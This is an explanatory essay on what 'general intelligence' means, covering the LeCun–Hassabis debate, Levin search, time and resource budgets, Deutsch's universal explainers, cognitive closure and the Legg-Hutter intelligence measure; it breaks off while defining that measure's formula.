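# General intelligence as the ability to solve problems given time and resources, and whether a ceiling lies above human ability

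## What the definition says and what it leaves open

General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including kinds the solver has not met before. A program that only translates, or only plays chess, is narrow. Researchers who want to build a machine with the broader ability call their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, describes it as competence that transfers across arbitrary tasks. Under a more ambitious common definition, a system is generally intelligent if it can solve any problem, or learn to, given enough time and resources. In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers disagreed in public about whether even humans have general intelligence.

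Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, started the debate on 15 December 2025 in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general, which is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he thinks humans play terribly because the brain lacks the memory to search the branching tree of possible moves.

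Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it meets, but he calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He holds that human brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that humans had invented chess at all. LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level".

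Two months later, LeCun and his co-authors denied the charge of confusion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), and said that humans are neither general nor universal. They also rejected the idea that the dispute is merely semantic, because the definition sets the goal of a whole research field. The same month, LeCun told a summit in India that people think they are general only because they can't imagine problems they don't understand, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

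Goldfeder and colleagues define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently across all computable environments, an idea they take from a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, is the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. Both cover the same set of tasks, but slow learning counts against the learner only under universal intelligence. For example, someone who could learn any of the world's languages, given a few years for each, would be general about languages in Hassabis's sense. To meet the universal standard, she would have to do well in whichever country she landed in, and her score would include all the conversations she botched while learning.

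Not everyone follows this usage. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that human intelligence is universal because humans can't learn to do everything that is physically possible. That comes close to denying that human intelligence is general in Hassabis's sense. So LeCun had a point about vocabulary, but there is also a real disagreement about how much a human brain could learn and whether an ability counts if its owner could never live long enough to use it.

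### The definition and its five blanks

The definition "any problem, given enough time and resources" doesn't specify which problems count, how they rank in difficulty, how much time and resources the solver gets, how completely it must cover the problems, or up to what maximum. All of these must be specified before the definition can be applied to an actual system, and people who specify them differently can disagree about whether the same system passes.

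Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by which problems they cover. Some cover anything at all, some anything important, some anything humans can do, and some only the important things humans can do. Hassabis has used more than one. His December reply was about anything computable, but the paper also quotes an earlier statement of his that AGI should manage "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Humans as a species meet the earlier standard more or less by definition, and the dispute is over whether they also meet the December one.

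When a system solves some problems and fails others, judging how far it has got requires ranking the problems, and there is no obvious way to rank them. LeCun brought up Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse. He said that machines could do calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can. Ranking problems by human effort puts calculus well above jumping onto a shelf, but ranking them by the effort needed to build a machine that solves them puts it well below.

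The definition sets no time limit, so "enough time" could be an afternoon or longer than the universe has existed. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) instead defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments using limited resources. A machine that would find every answer after a trillion years of blind search qualifies under the common definition, but has not shown much intelligence under Xu's.

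The gap in the definition that is easiest to miss is the range of problems a solver must be able to solve. Taken literally, "any" means that a single problem it cannot solve disqualifies it. If Anyone Builds It instead treats generality as a matter of degree, with humans far more general than a chess computer but not perfectly general. It acknowledges that this is not yet a measure, citing the lack of a known satisfactory way to quantify the challenges and environments over which one system is more general than another. A scale of generality would also need a top, which raises the question of what the maximum is.

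### Where the idea comes from

The ambition to build a general problem solver is nearly as old as the field of artificial intelligence. In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, began work on a program they named the General Problem Solver. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If something blocks that operation, removing the obstacle becomes a new, smaller goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. When the largest disc was on the wrong peg with smaller discs on top of it, the program made clearing those discs its next goal. The same procedure worked on proofs in symbolic logic. But for each new kind of problem, a person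 had to supply what one might call the understanding of it: the objects, the permitted operations, and which operations reduced which differences.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, discussed this weakness in his 1987 essay *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*. He complained that a small addition to what a program was meant to do often meant rewriting the whole program, and that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. Twenty years later, in a remark quoted in the encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence*, he said there was still no general account of which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

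*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects experts' definitions of human intelligence, extracts what they have in common, and arrives at an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, unlike IQ, which only places a person relative to a larger group. They argued that a relative measure would work badly for machines, because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group changes with every advance in technology. Their informal definition says "a wide range" where the common definition says "any", although the formula they build from it covers every computable environment. The informal definition also doesn't mention time or resources. That part of the common definition comes from the mathematical theory of computation, and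 the rest of the argument relies on a few of that theory's terms.

### The basic terms

A *problem*, or task, is a situation with a stated test of success. "Find the shortest round trip through these ten towns" qualifies, but "Be a good friend" doesn't until somebody says what would count as succeeding. The choice of test can change who ranks highest. Legg and Hutter point out that if survival or number of offspring were the test of animal intelligence, bacteria might rank first. In formal work, a problem is an environment that returns rewards, much as an experimenter gives food to a rat that takes the right turn. Rewards avoid the need for instructions, which a rat can't understand and a machine may not. The drawback, as Legg and Hutter concede, is that the score mixes up solving the task with working out what the task is.

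A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without using judgement. For example, a program can find the largest number in a list by storing the first number, comparing it with each later number in turn, and keeping the larger each time.

A *Turing machine* is Alan Turing's 1936 model of the simplest device that can run programs. It has a finite table of rules and an endless tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. A machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing every 1 to a 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank. It writes a 1 there and stops. For example, it turns 1011 into 1100.

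A problem is *computable* if a program can solve it in a finite number of steps. Whether 1,000,003 is prime is computable, since a program can try every smaller divisor. But not every problem is computable. Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program it might be given, whether that program will ever stop.

*Universality* is the ability to carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. A phone that runs games written for a 1980s console is a limited example, because it imitates a machine with quite different hardware. Elwes (2012), in *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, notes that computing systems past a certain complexity can all imitate each other in this way, so it is no objection that a brain doesn't look like a Turing machine. According to *Turing Complete*, a set of university lecture slides, universality requires only a finite set of states and rules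 plus an infinite tape. No physical object has an infinite tape, which is why Hassabis wrote that brains are *approximate* Turing machines.

Universality is easy to confuse with universal intelligence, and the December exchange makes little sense to anyone who confuses them. An old laptop has universality, as nearly as any physical thing can, but hardly any intelligence. Hassabis appeals to universality to argue that the brain is general, but he does not claim that it has universal intelligence.

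*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has very high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The exact figure depends somewhat on the programming language. Theorists use the idea to describe how complex an environment is.

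Finally, a *resource budget* is the time, memory, energy and data that a solver may use on a problem. Most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads in ten seconds, but most of them can do it with paper and ten minutes. A report that they can or can't do the multiplication is therefore incomplete unless it states the budget.

### Doing and learning, one person and many

The words "or learn to" join two abilities, and a system often has one without the other. Goldfeder and colleagues separate definitions based on what a system can already do from definitions based on what it can learn to do. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which concerns what they can already do. If Anyone Builds It emphasises learning and illustrates it with two newcomers to a town, one who memorises the routes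 she needs and another who studies a map. The memoriser may be faster on her regular drives, but she will struggle when she has to go somewhere new. Which newcomer is the better navigator therefore depends on whether the test uses familiar or new destinations.

The same page compares Deep Blue, IBM's chess-only program, with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm went on to excel at chess and Atari video games, so AlphaGo was the more general of the two. The learning procedure carried over to those games, but a network trained only on Go still can't play chess, just as Deep Blue couldn't play Go. Anyone who calls such a system general therefore has to say whether they mean the trained player or the procedure that produced it. The same question arises for people, since a newborn can do almost nothing but can learn a great deal.

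Learning also makes the definition harder to refute. If a system fails today, its defender can reply that it would have learned in time, but that claim can be tested only if someone has specified how much time and data the system gets. Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, partly because a list of everything it should be able to do would never end.

A similar slide, from one person to many, occurs in the familiar argument that human intelligence is general because it can be applied to medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. No individual does all of these well. Each person covers a little of the list, and much of what the species covers together depends on tools. Humans fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale, as *If Anyone Builds It* puts it, but inside metal shells that they built.

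LeCun and Hassabis were partly discussing different things. LeCun's chess example concerns one unaided brain choosing a move. Hassabis replies by citing science, the Boeing 747 and the invention of chess, which were the work of many people over generations, aided by writing, instruments and factories. One can agree with both, but a claim about what "humans" can do has to specify the person or group and the tools they have. Tools complicate such claims because a club player using a chess engine can beat any grandmaster, but nobody would credit the player with the win.

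### Two readings of "maximum"

A ceiling on a solver's performance can mean two things. The *human maximum* is the best performance that any human reaches, with the person, group and tools specified. The *theoretical limit* is the best performance that logic, computation, physics and the available information allow. In ordinary talk people switch between the two without noticing, and for many tasks this does little harm. In noughts and crosses, for example, the two are the same, because a careful ten-year-old already plays perfectly.

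Chess is different. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player in history, and he is at or very near the limit of what one unaided person can do under a tournament clock. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether he is "actually any good at chess" and answer that he is good only relative to humans, who are bad at it. They point out that computers play far better, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult.

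Their comparison stops short of the theoretical limit. The rules of chess force every game to end, so under perfect play each position is a win, a draw or a loss. A player at the limit would never turn a won position into a drawn one, or a drawn position into a lost one. Nobody has shown that today's engines play like that, or worked out the result of perfect play from the starting position. We therefore know that chess can be played better than Carlsen plays it, but not how much better than the engines it could be played.

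Hassabis accepts that Carlsen may not be strictly optimal, because Carlsen has finite memory and limited time to decide. The best chess that anything could play with a human brain's memory and a few minutes per move is presumably much weaker than perfect chess. Carlsen might be far from perfect but fairly close to the best possible within those limits. Neither his rivals' results nor his losses to a computer that examines millions of positions a second can show whether this is true.

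## What unlimited time and memory would allow

Hassabis's claim that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time and memory, goes back to the paper in which Turing introduced his machine. Turing modelled the machine on a person doing sums on squared paper, and anyone who can look up a row in a table can follow its steps. Some universal machines have fewer than thirty rules, few enough to learn by heart, and the person can write the program on the paper along with the data. So a trained person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation that a computer can.

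In his December reply to Hassabis, LeCun granted that a person with unlimited paper is Turing complete, the usual term for having universality. But he added that the human brain is horribly inefficient at most computational problems, so on any fixed budget, such as a chess clock, it falls far short of the best possible performance. Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, call the universality of the brain on its own "far from an obvious fact", and say that finite memory, time and attention would in any case leave it able to handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems. The two statements are compatible because a brain alone runs out of memory on a long enough computation, whereas a person using paper can buy more. She would also have to live for a very long time and keep rechecking her work, since one miscopied symbol can ruin everything after it.

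Universality determines which computations she can carry out, but to solve a problem she also needs the right program. Nobody has written the instructions for curing Alzheimer's disease, so nobody can follow them. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, made this point to the psychologist Steven Pinker. He said that a universal machine can run a program for speaking any language, but that it has almost nothing built in, and the real work is creating the knowledge that goes into the program. The one way to avoid that work is to try every possible program.

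### Trying every program

In a two-page paper in 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin stated that an optimal universal search method exists for problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide by Marcus Hutter, begins its explanation of the idea with two programs for the same problem. If you don't know which is faster, you can run them side by side, each at half speed, and stop when one gives an answer. You will wait at most twice as long as the faster program would have taken alone.

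Levin search does this with all programs at once. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have equal shares of the computer's time. A program that is *l* bits long gets a share of 2⁻ˡ, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and an 11-bit program gets half of that. The programs must be written in a code where no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole. Most of these programs are useless because they either run forever or print something irrelevant. The search tests each output against the problem and halts at the first success.

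*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes how an ordinary computer can get the same effect by running programs one after another in rounds. Each round doubles the total time and divides it among the programs in the same proportions. In a round with 1,024 units of time, for example, a 3-bit program may run for 128 steps and a 9-bit program for 2. If neither succeeds, the next round restarts them and lets them run for up to 256 and 4 steps. Restarting wastes some work, but all the earlier rounds together take no more time than the last one.

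If some program of *l* bits finds a solution in *t* steps, including the time to check it, Levin search will find a solution in about 2ˡ × *t* steps, so each extra bit doubles the search time. For a 100-bit program that needs a million steps, the search takes about 10³⁶ steps, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about 40 billion years, three times the age of the universe. Yet 100 bits is only about as much as a dozen letters of ordinary text. With a 50-bit program and the same million steps, the search would take about 19 minutes.

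Theorists nevertheless call Levin search optimal because, as *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* explains, its slowdown may be huge but doesn't depend on the size of the problem. For example, when splitting a number into its prime factors, Levin search is slower than the best possible program by a fixed multiple, which is the same for numbers of ten digits and of ten thousand. This is true even if nobody has discovered that program yet. Levin search is useless in practice because a serious factoring program runs to thousands of bits, which makes the multiple enormous. In *The New AI*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber finds it surprising that many books on search algorithms don't even mention the method.

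The search also needs a quick way to check each candidate answer. Factoring suits it well because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. But checking a proposed cure requires a clinical trial, and Pinker pointed out to Deutsch that no amount of computing makes trials instantaneous. Chance also makes checking harder, since a strategy that wins one game of poker may have won by luck. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that Levin search assumes a fast way to verify candidates, and adapts it to tasks that involve chance. Data is therefore a separate resource, which unlimited time and memory don't supply.

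Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to do without the check. His algorithm divides its time between three jobs:

- A tenth goes on listing every possible mathematical proof and picking out those which show that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit.
- A tenth goes on calculating those time limits for the particular input.
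- The remaining eight tenths go on running whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit.

Hutter proved that the total time is at most five times the limit for the best such program, plus some overheads. His example is multiplying two *n* by *n* grids of numbers. The textbook method takes roughly *n*³ steps, and a cleverer one takes roughly *n*²·⁸¹. If a method taking *n*² log *n* steps exists, along with a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm would be about as fast on large enough grids, even though nobody has found that method.

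Hutter replaced Levin's huge multiple with a fixed number of extra steps, which is better for very large inputs, but that number doubles with every bit added to the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰. Hutter admits that these constants are "tremendous". He notes that people have applied Levin search successfully when they used it carefully, and he expects the same of his own algorithm. He concedes that his algorithm doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems.

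### Why the definition needs a budget

The Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull, writing around 1305, wanted a general art that could solve every solvable problem. *General Intelligence* (2017), a chapter in José Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds*, puts Llull's ambition in modern terms. A problem is solvable if some policy using finite resources does well enough at it, and the question is whether a single policy could do well enough at all of them. For problems with checkable answers, Levin search comes close to what Llull wanted, and its instructions fit on a page. It contains no knowledge about any particular problem and doesn't improve with practice, even after factoring a million numbers.

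Yet Levin search fits "can solve any problem, given enough time and resources" at least as well as any human does. Anyone who uses that definition without limiting time and memory has to count blind enumeration as general intelligence or say what disqualifies it. The reason could be that Levin search doesn't learn, but much of the benefit of learning is that it saves time and effort on the next problem, which doesn't matter if time is unlimited. Requiring learning for that benefit puts a resource limit back into the definition.

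The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses a similar example in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some fixed length. A machine could hold a human-like conversation just by looking up each reply. The philosopher Ned Block had used such a machine to argue that behaving intelligently isn't enough for being intelligent. Aaronson focuses on the table's size. With 30 symbols to choose from, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ different texts of 500 characters, whereas the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. The interesting question is therefore whether a program of reasonable size and speed could hold the conversation, since it is trivial that some program could.

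A budget also changes which problems a solver can solve at all. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. Time here is measured by how the number of steps grows with the length *n* of the input. For example, some problems can be solved in *n*³ steps, but no program can solve them in *n*².

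The proof uses a trick much like the one Turing used on the halting problem. The task is to read the text of a program that answers yes or no, work out what that program would answer within *n*² steps if given its own text, and then give the opposite answer. A program with *n*³ steps can do this because it has enough time to imitate the other program and reverse its answer. If a program could do the task in only *n*² steps, then when given its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. This is impossible, so no such program exists. A similar theorem holds for memory.

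That task is contrived, but the theorem has consequences for more familiar ones. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that chess, extended to boards of any size, is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this means no program can decide who wins from every position in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size. The result doesn't establish how hard chess is on the ordinary board, since a big enough table could in principle store the answer for every position.

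No finite budget is enough for every computable problem, so there is no natural point at which more time stops helping. Two solvers that could each solve every computable problem with unlimited time, such as Levin search and a mathematician with endless paper, can still differ enormously in what they solve in a week. No program can solve the halting problem, even with unlimited time and memory.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. By "insufficient" he means that the system has limited processing power and memory, that new tasks can arrive at any moment with their own deadlines, and that it may have no ready method for a task. An emergency doctor works under these conditions. She can't run every test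 on every patient, and much of her skill lies in deciding what she can safely leave out. Xu's definition also assumes limited resources.

Wang argues that a system with unlimited time has no use for intelligence, because it never has to choose what to think about. His definition therefore excludes Levin search and AIXI, the idealised agent that has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score but that no real computer could run. It also excludes a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses from a stored list of moves, which seems right. However, the definition specifies only the conditions a system works under. Two systems can both be short of time and still differ greatly in how much they achieve, so anyone comparing them has to choose how much time and memory to allow.

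### People as universal explainers

Deutsch accepts that people have limited time and memory, but he thinks any other mind could exceed ours only by having more of either. He makes this argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form.

The first half of the argument concerns hardware. According to the essay, the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as precisely as one likes. Such objects include brains and any alien or artificial mind. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) adds that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate the computations of any other. Deutsch concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of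 speed or memory capacity". People can use technology to make up for both limitations. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

The second half is about software. Deutsch thinks people are distinctive because they create explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. In his view, the details of a good explanation are hard to change without spoiling it. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons well by this standard. The Greek myth of Persephone, who spends part of each year in the underworld, explains them badly, because any other quarrel among the gods would have worked as well. A universal explainer can create any explanation that any other mind can. Deutsch suspects that humans reached this ability in a single jump, much as computers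 become universal once they have the right few operations.

Deutsch is clear that being a universal explainer doesn't follow from being a universal computer. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron, even though he thinks apes create no explanations. So the Turing completeness of brains can't show that humans are universal explainers, because it would show the same about apes. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion of his book, argued that if understanding is more than computing, there is no longer a strong reason to think that people can understand everything, because nobody can list the things they are unable to think of.

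Deutsch would not count Levin search as thinking either. In his 2019 essay, he agrees that the quest for understanding is a kind of search, through a space of ideas far too large to explore exhaustively. But this search has no predetermined goal, because people revise their goals along the way. Levin search needs a fixed test of success before it can start, so it can't be a search of this kind. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch gave the example that nobody in 1900 would have guessed that plentiful power in 2000 would come from knowledge about the uranium atom. A machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have found nuclear power, however long it ran. In his view, a general problem-solver must be able to consider any idea, because nobody can tell in advance which one a problem will require.

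### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways in which a mind could far surpass ours. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, Bostrom estimates, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking.

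Deutsch accepts that minds could be faster or more numerous than ours, but he denies that they could be qualitatively better. Bostrom argues that they could. Chimpanzees don't fall behind us merely because they think slowly or live in small groups, and it is hard to believe that a chimpanzee would discover calculus even if it had a million years. Some people with otherwise normal abilities can't recognise a simple tune. There may likewise be faculties that every human lacks, and a mind that had them might easily solve problems that we find impossible.

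In his interview with Patel, Deutsch raised the possibility that there are concepts we could never grasp, and argued against it with a thought experiment about love. Suppose feeling love requires a particular piece of brain hardware, and someone is born without it. The missing part can only be a kind of computer, which receives and sends electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so the person could have one fitted and then feel love. The same argument applies to any faculty an alien might have.

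This is a good reply to the claim that some thoughts are forever out of reach, but it concedes much of Bostrom's position. If we would need new brain parts to follow an alien's reasoning, then until we get them, the alien's mind is better than ours in a way that extra time alone wouldn't fix. Deutsch might say that we could simulate the new part on paper, so the difference is one of speed and memory after all. Bostrom accepts that each of his forms of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so they are equal in what they could achieve indirectly. The two seem to agree more about what people could eventually become than about what they are like now.

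Simulating a better mind on paper helps less than it sounds, as chess shows. Turing designed a chess program before any computer could run it, so in 1952 he played a game by working through the instructions himself, taking about half an hour per move. He lost to a colleague, Alick Glennie. The same exercise would take much longer with today's engines. An ordinary computer performs around ten billion basic operations a second. Someone who did one of these each second, without sleeping, would need more than 300 years to reproduce one second of the computer's work. She would eventually arrive at an excellent move without understanding why it was good.

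So she can play better chess than Carlsen if she has a very long time, but it would be odd to say that she understands chess better than he does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a similar case, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following a rulebook. One commenter in the forum discussion of Deutsch's book applies this to Deutsch's favourite example, Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. The commenter says the pencil helped because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason with them further. Another commenter says that with endless time and a notebook he could probably work out a certain astronomically large number, but couldn't tell himself any story about the result.

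Deutsch can agree with all of this, because his claim is about creating explanations, and copying out a computation isn't explaining it. He would say that the person could also come to understand why the engine's move is good. Sometimes she could, such as when the move wins a knight. But a move may be good only because ten million lines of play all end well. "The search found no good reply" explains it in a sense, but doesn't help anyone find the next such move. A fuller explanation may be too long for a human to hold in mind. Whether that is a limit on memory or on understanding is partly a question of definition, but a solver with more memory would have a large advantage either way.

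If all people are universal explainers, it is also hard to explain why some find quantum computing easy and others never learn to read. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post critical of Deutsch, compares his view to saying that all Turing-complete computers are equally capable. Patel told Deutsch that, according to a national literacy survey, over a fifth of Americans couldn't manage tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that hardware is to blame only in cases such as brain damage. He said other people lack the relevant knowledge or culture, or don't want to do what it takes to acquire it, like a friend of his who would like to speak Mandarin but will never put in the work.

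Patel then said that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores about as similar as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch answered that parents may be responding to some unknown trait that such twins share. This is possible, but he could not say what the trait is, and he is usually harsh on claims that come without an explanation. Pinker, in the dialogue with Deutsch, was more careful about what this kind of evidence shows. He said that heritability measures differences within a group and can't explain how any one person came up with a new idea. So the twin studies don't refute the claim that everybody could in principle understand quantum computing. They do suggest that some people would need much longer than others, which matters for any definition of intelligence that limits time or resources.

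Aaronson's essay helps to show that a difference of "only speed and memory" can be very large. He argues that the gap between ten seconds and a time longer than the age of the universe is hardly a detail, though philosophers have often assumed that once we know a problem is computable, how long it takes is a matter for engineers. When a task doubles in difficulty with each item added, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. Aaronson also asks what we mean when we say that we know the largest known prime number but not the next one up. We have a method that would certainly find the next one, but we don't count that as knowing it because the method would take too long.

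Similarly, one could say that a person who would need a billion years of study to understand a theory has no meaningful ability to understand it. But this does less damage to Deutsch's claim than it seems to, because his claim is about how we compare with other minds, and a problem that takes exponential time for us does so for aliens too. He told Patel that there are route-planning problems we couldn't solve within the age of the universe. Aaronson's point does count against anyone who infers "people can solve any problem" from "people are universal", and the common definition makes that inference easy to draw.

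### Problems that might be closed to us

Some philosophers think that we could never solve certain problems, no matter how much speed or memory we had. Boudry (2019) describes their reasoning and calls the view a "curious form of pessimism". They argue that evolution gave us brains for surviving and reproducing, not for working out the structure of the universe, so it would be strange if we could understand all of it.

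The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A rat can learn its way through many mazes, but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime number. Chomsky doesn't see why humans should be the only animal without such limits. He also argues that our limits and our abilities come from the same source. The genes that enable an embryo to grow arms also keep it from growing wings, and whatever makes a child so quick to learn a human language probably makes other kinds of thought difficult or impossible.

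Colin McGinn made the idea more precise in a 1989 paper on consciousness. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that we are closed to it. We know about consciousness by introspection and about the brain by observation, and neither shows us both. He argues that the theories we build from observation use concepts that resemble what we observe, so they will never arrive at the property that links the brain and consciousness. McGinn thinks that nothing about consciousness is miraculous, and that a different type of mind might find the explanation easy.

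In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If Rees means that our brains lack the speed or memory, Deutsch says, computers will help us, as pencil and paper already do. If Rees means that we couldn't understand these things even with such help, Deutsch argues that this amounts to claiming the world can't be explained, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

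The second part of this reply is hasty. A prime-numbered maze baffles a rat, but it isn't supernatural, and others can explain the world rats live in. Deutsch answers that people, unlike rats, are universal explainers, which is the very claim Rees and McGinn doubt.

Deutsch gives a better reply in his interview with Patel, saying that anyone who thinks something is impossible should explain why. Mathematicians have done this by proving that some statements can't be settled by any proof. Calling it arrogant to expect to understand everything doesn't explain why we couldn't. Deutsch adds that even a proven limit of this kind need not stop us from understanding nature. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it down, name it and study its properties, although they couldn't make some predictions.

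This is a fair complaint about the argument from evolution, which doesn't identify anything specific that we can't understand. It is less fair to McGinn, who does say which problem is closed to us and why. His argument is weakest where he claims that our theoretical concepts have to resemble what we observe. Physicists already work with curved spacetime and with particles that have no definite position, which aren't much like anything anyone has seen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a different objection to both McGinn and Chomsky. A monkey can't understand electrons, but it isn't puzzled by them either, because it can't ask about them. We can ask how the brain produces consciousness, which suggests that language has put us in a different position, though it doesn't prove that we'll be able to understand the answer.

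No experiment seems likely to settle the matter. Deutsch told Patel that his belief that all interesting problems are soluble is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. If people have failed to solve a problem for two thousand years, it might be beyond them, or they might need a new idea like the one about uranium. Both sides could also be right, because McGinn's claim concerns minds with our present ways of forming concepts, whereas Deutsch lets people add any hardware they lack. If people could understand consciousness only after a surgeon fitted a new brain part, McGinn would be right that they can't understand it with their present minds, and Deutsch would be right that they could come to understand it.

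## Which problems count

Whether humans can ever explain consciousness matters to the definition only if a general intelligence must be able to explain it. The definition can't literally cover "any problem", because no program can solve the halting problem. The widest set of problems on which theorists have built a measure of intelligence is all computable environments.

### All computable environments

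Legg and Hutter considered an even wider set, containing every environment whose behaviour follows some set of probabilities. They rejected it because some of those environments have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. Their own set requires only that the probabilities be computable, so it includes games that depend on tossing coins. They add that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics, given enough time, so the real world probably qualifies too.

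In their set-up, the agent and the environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward and the agent replying with an action. In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is the dollar the player keeps after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess "one", which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change her guess.

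An agent's result in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it trails 900 to 936. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, however long the game lasts.

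The Legg-Hutter score combines these results into one number. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a slightly more general version of the formula, which in its simplest form is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks an action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the terms for every computable environment.
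- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, also between 0 and 1.

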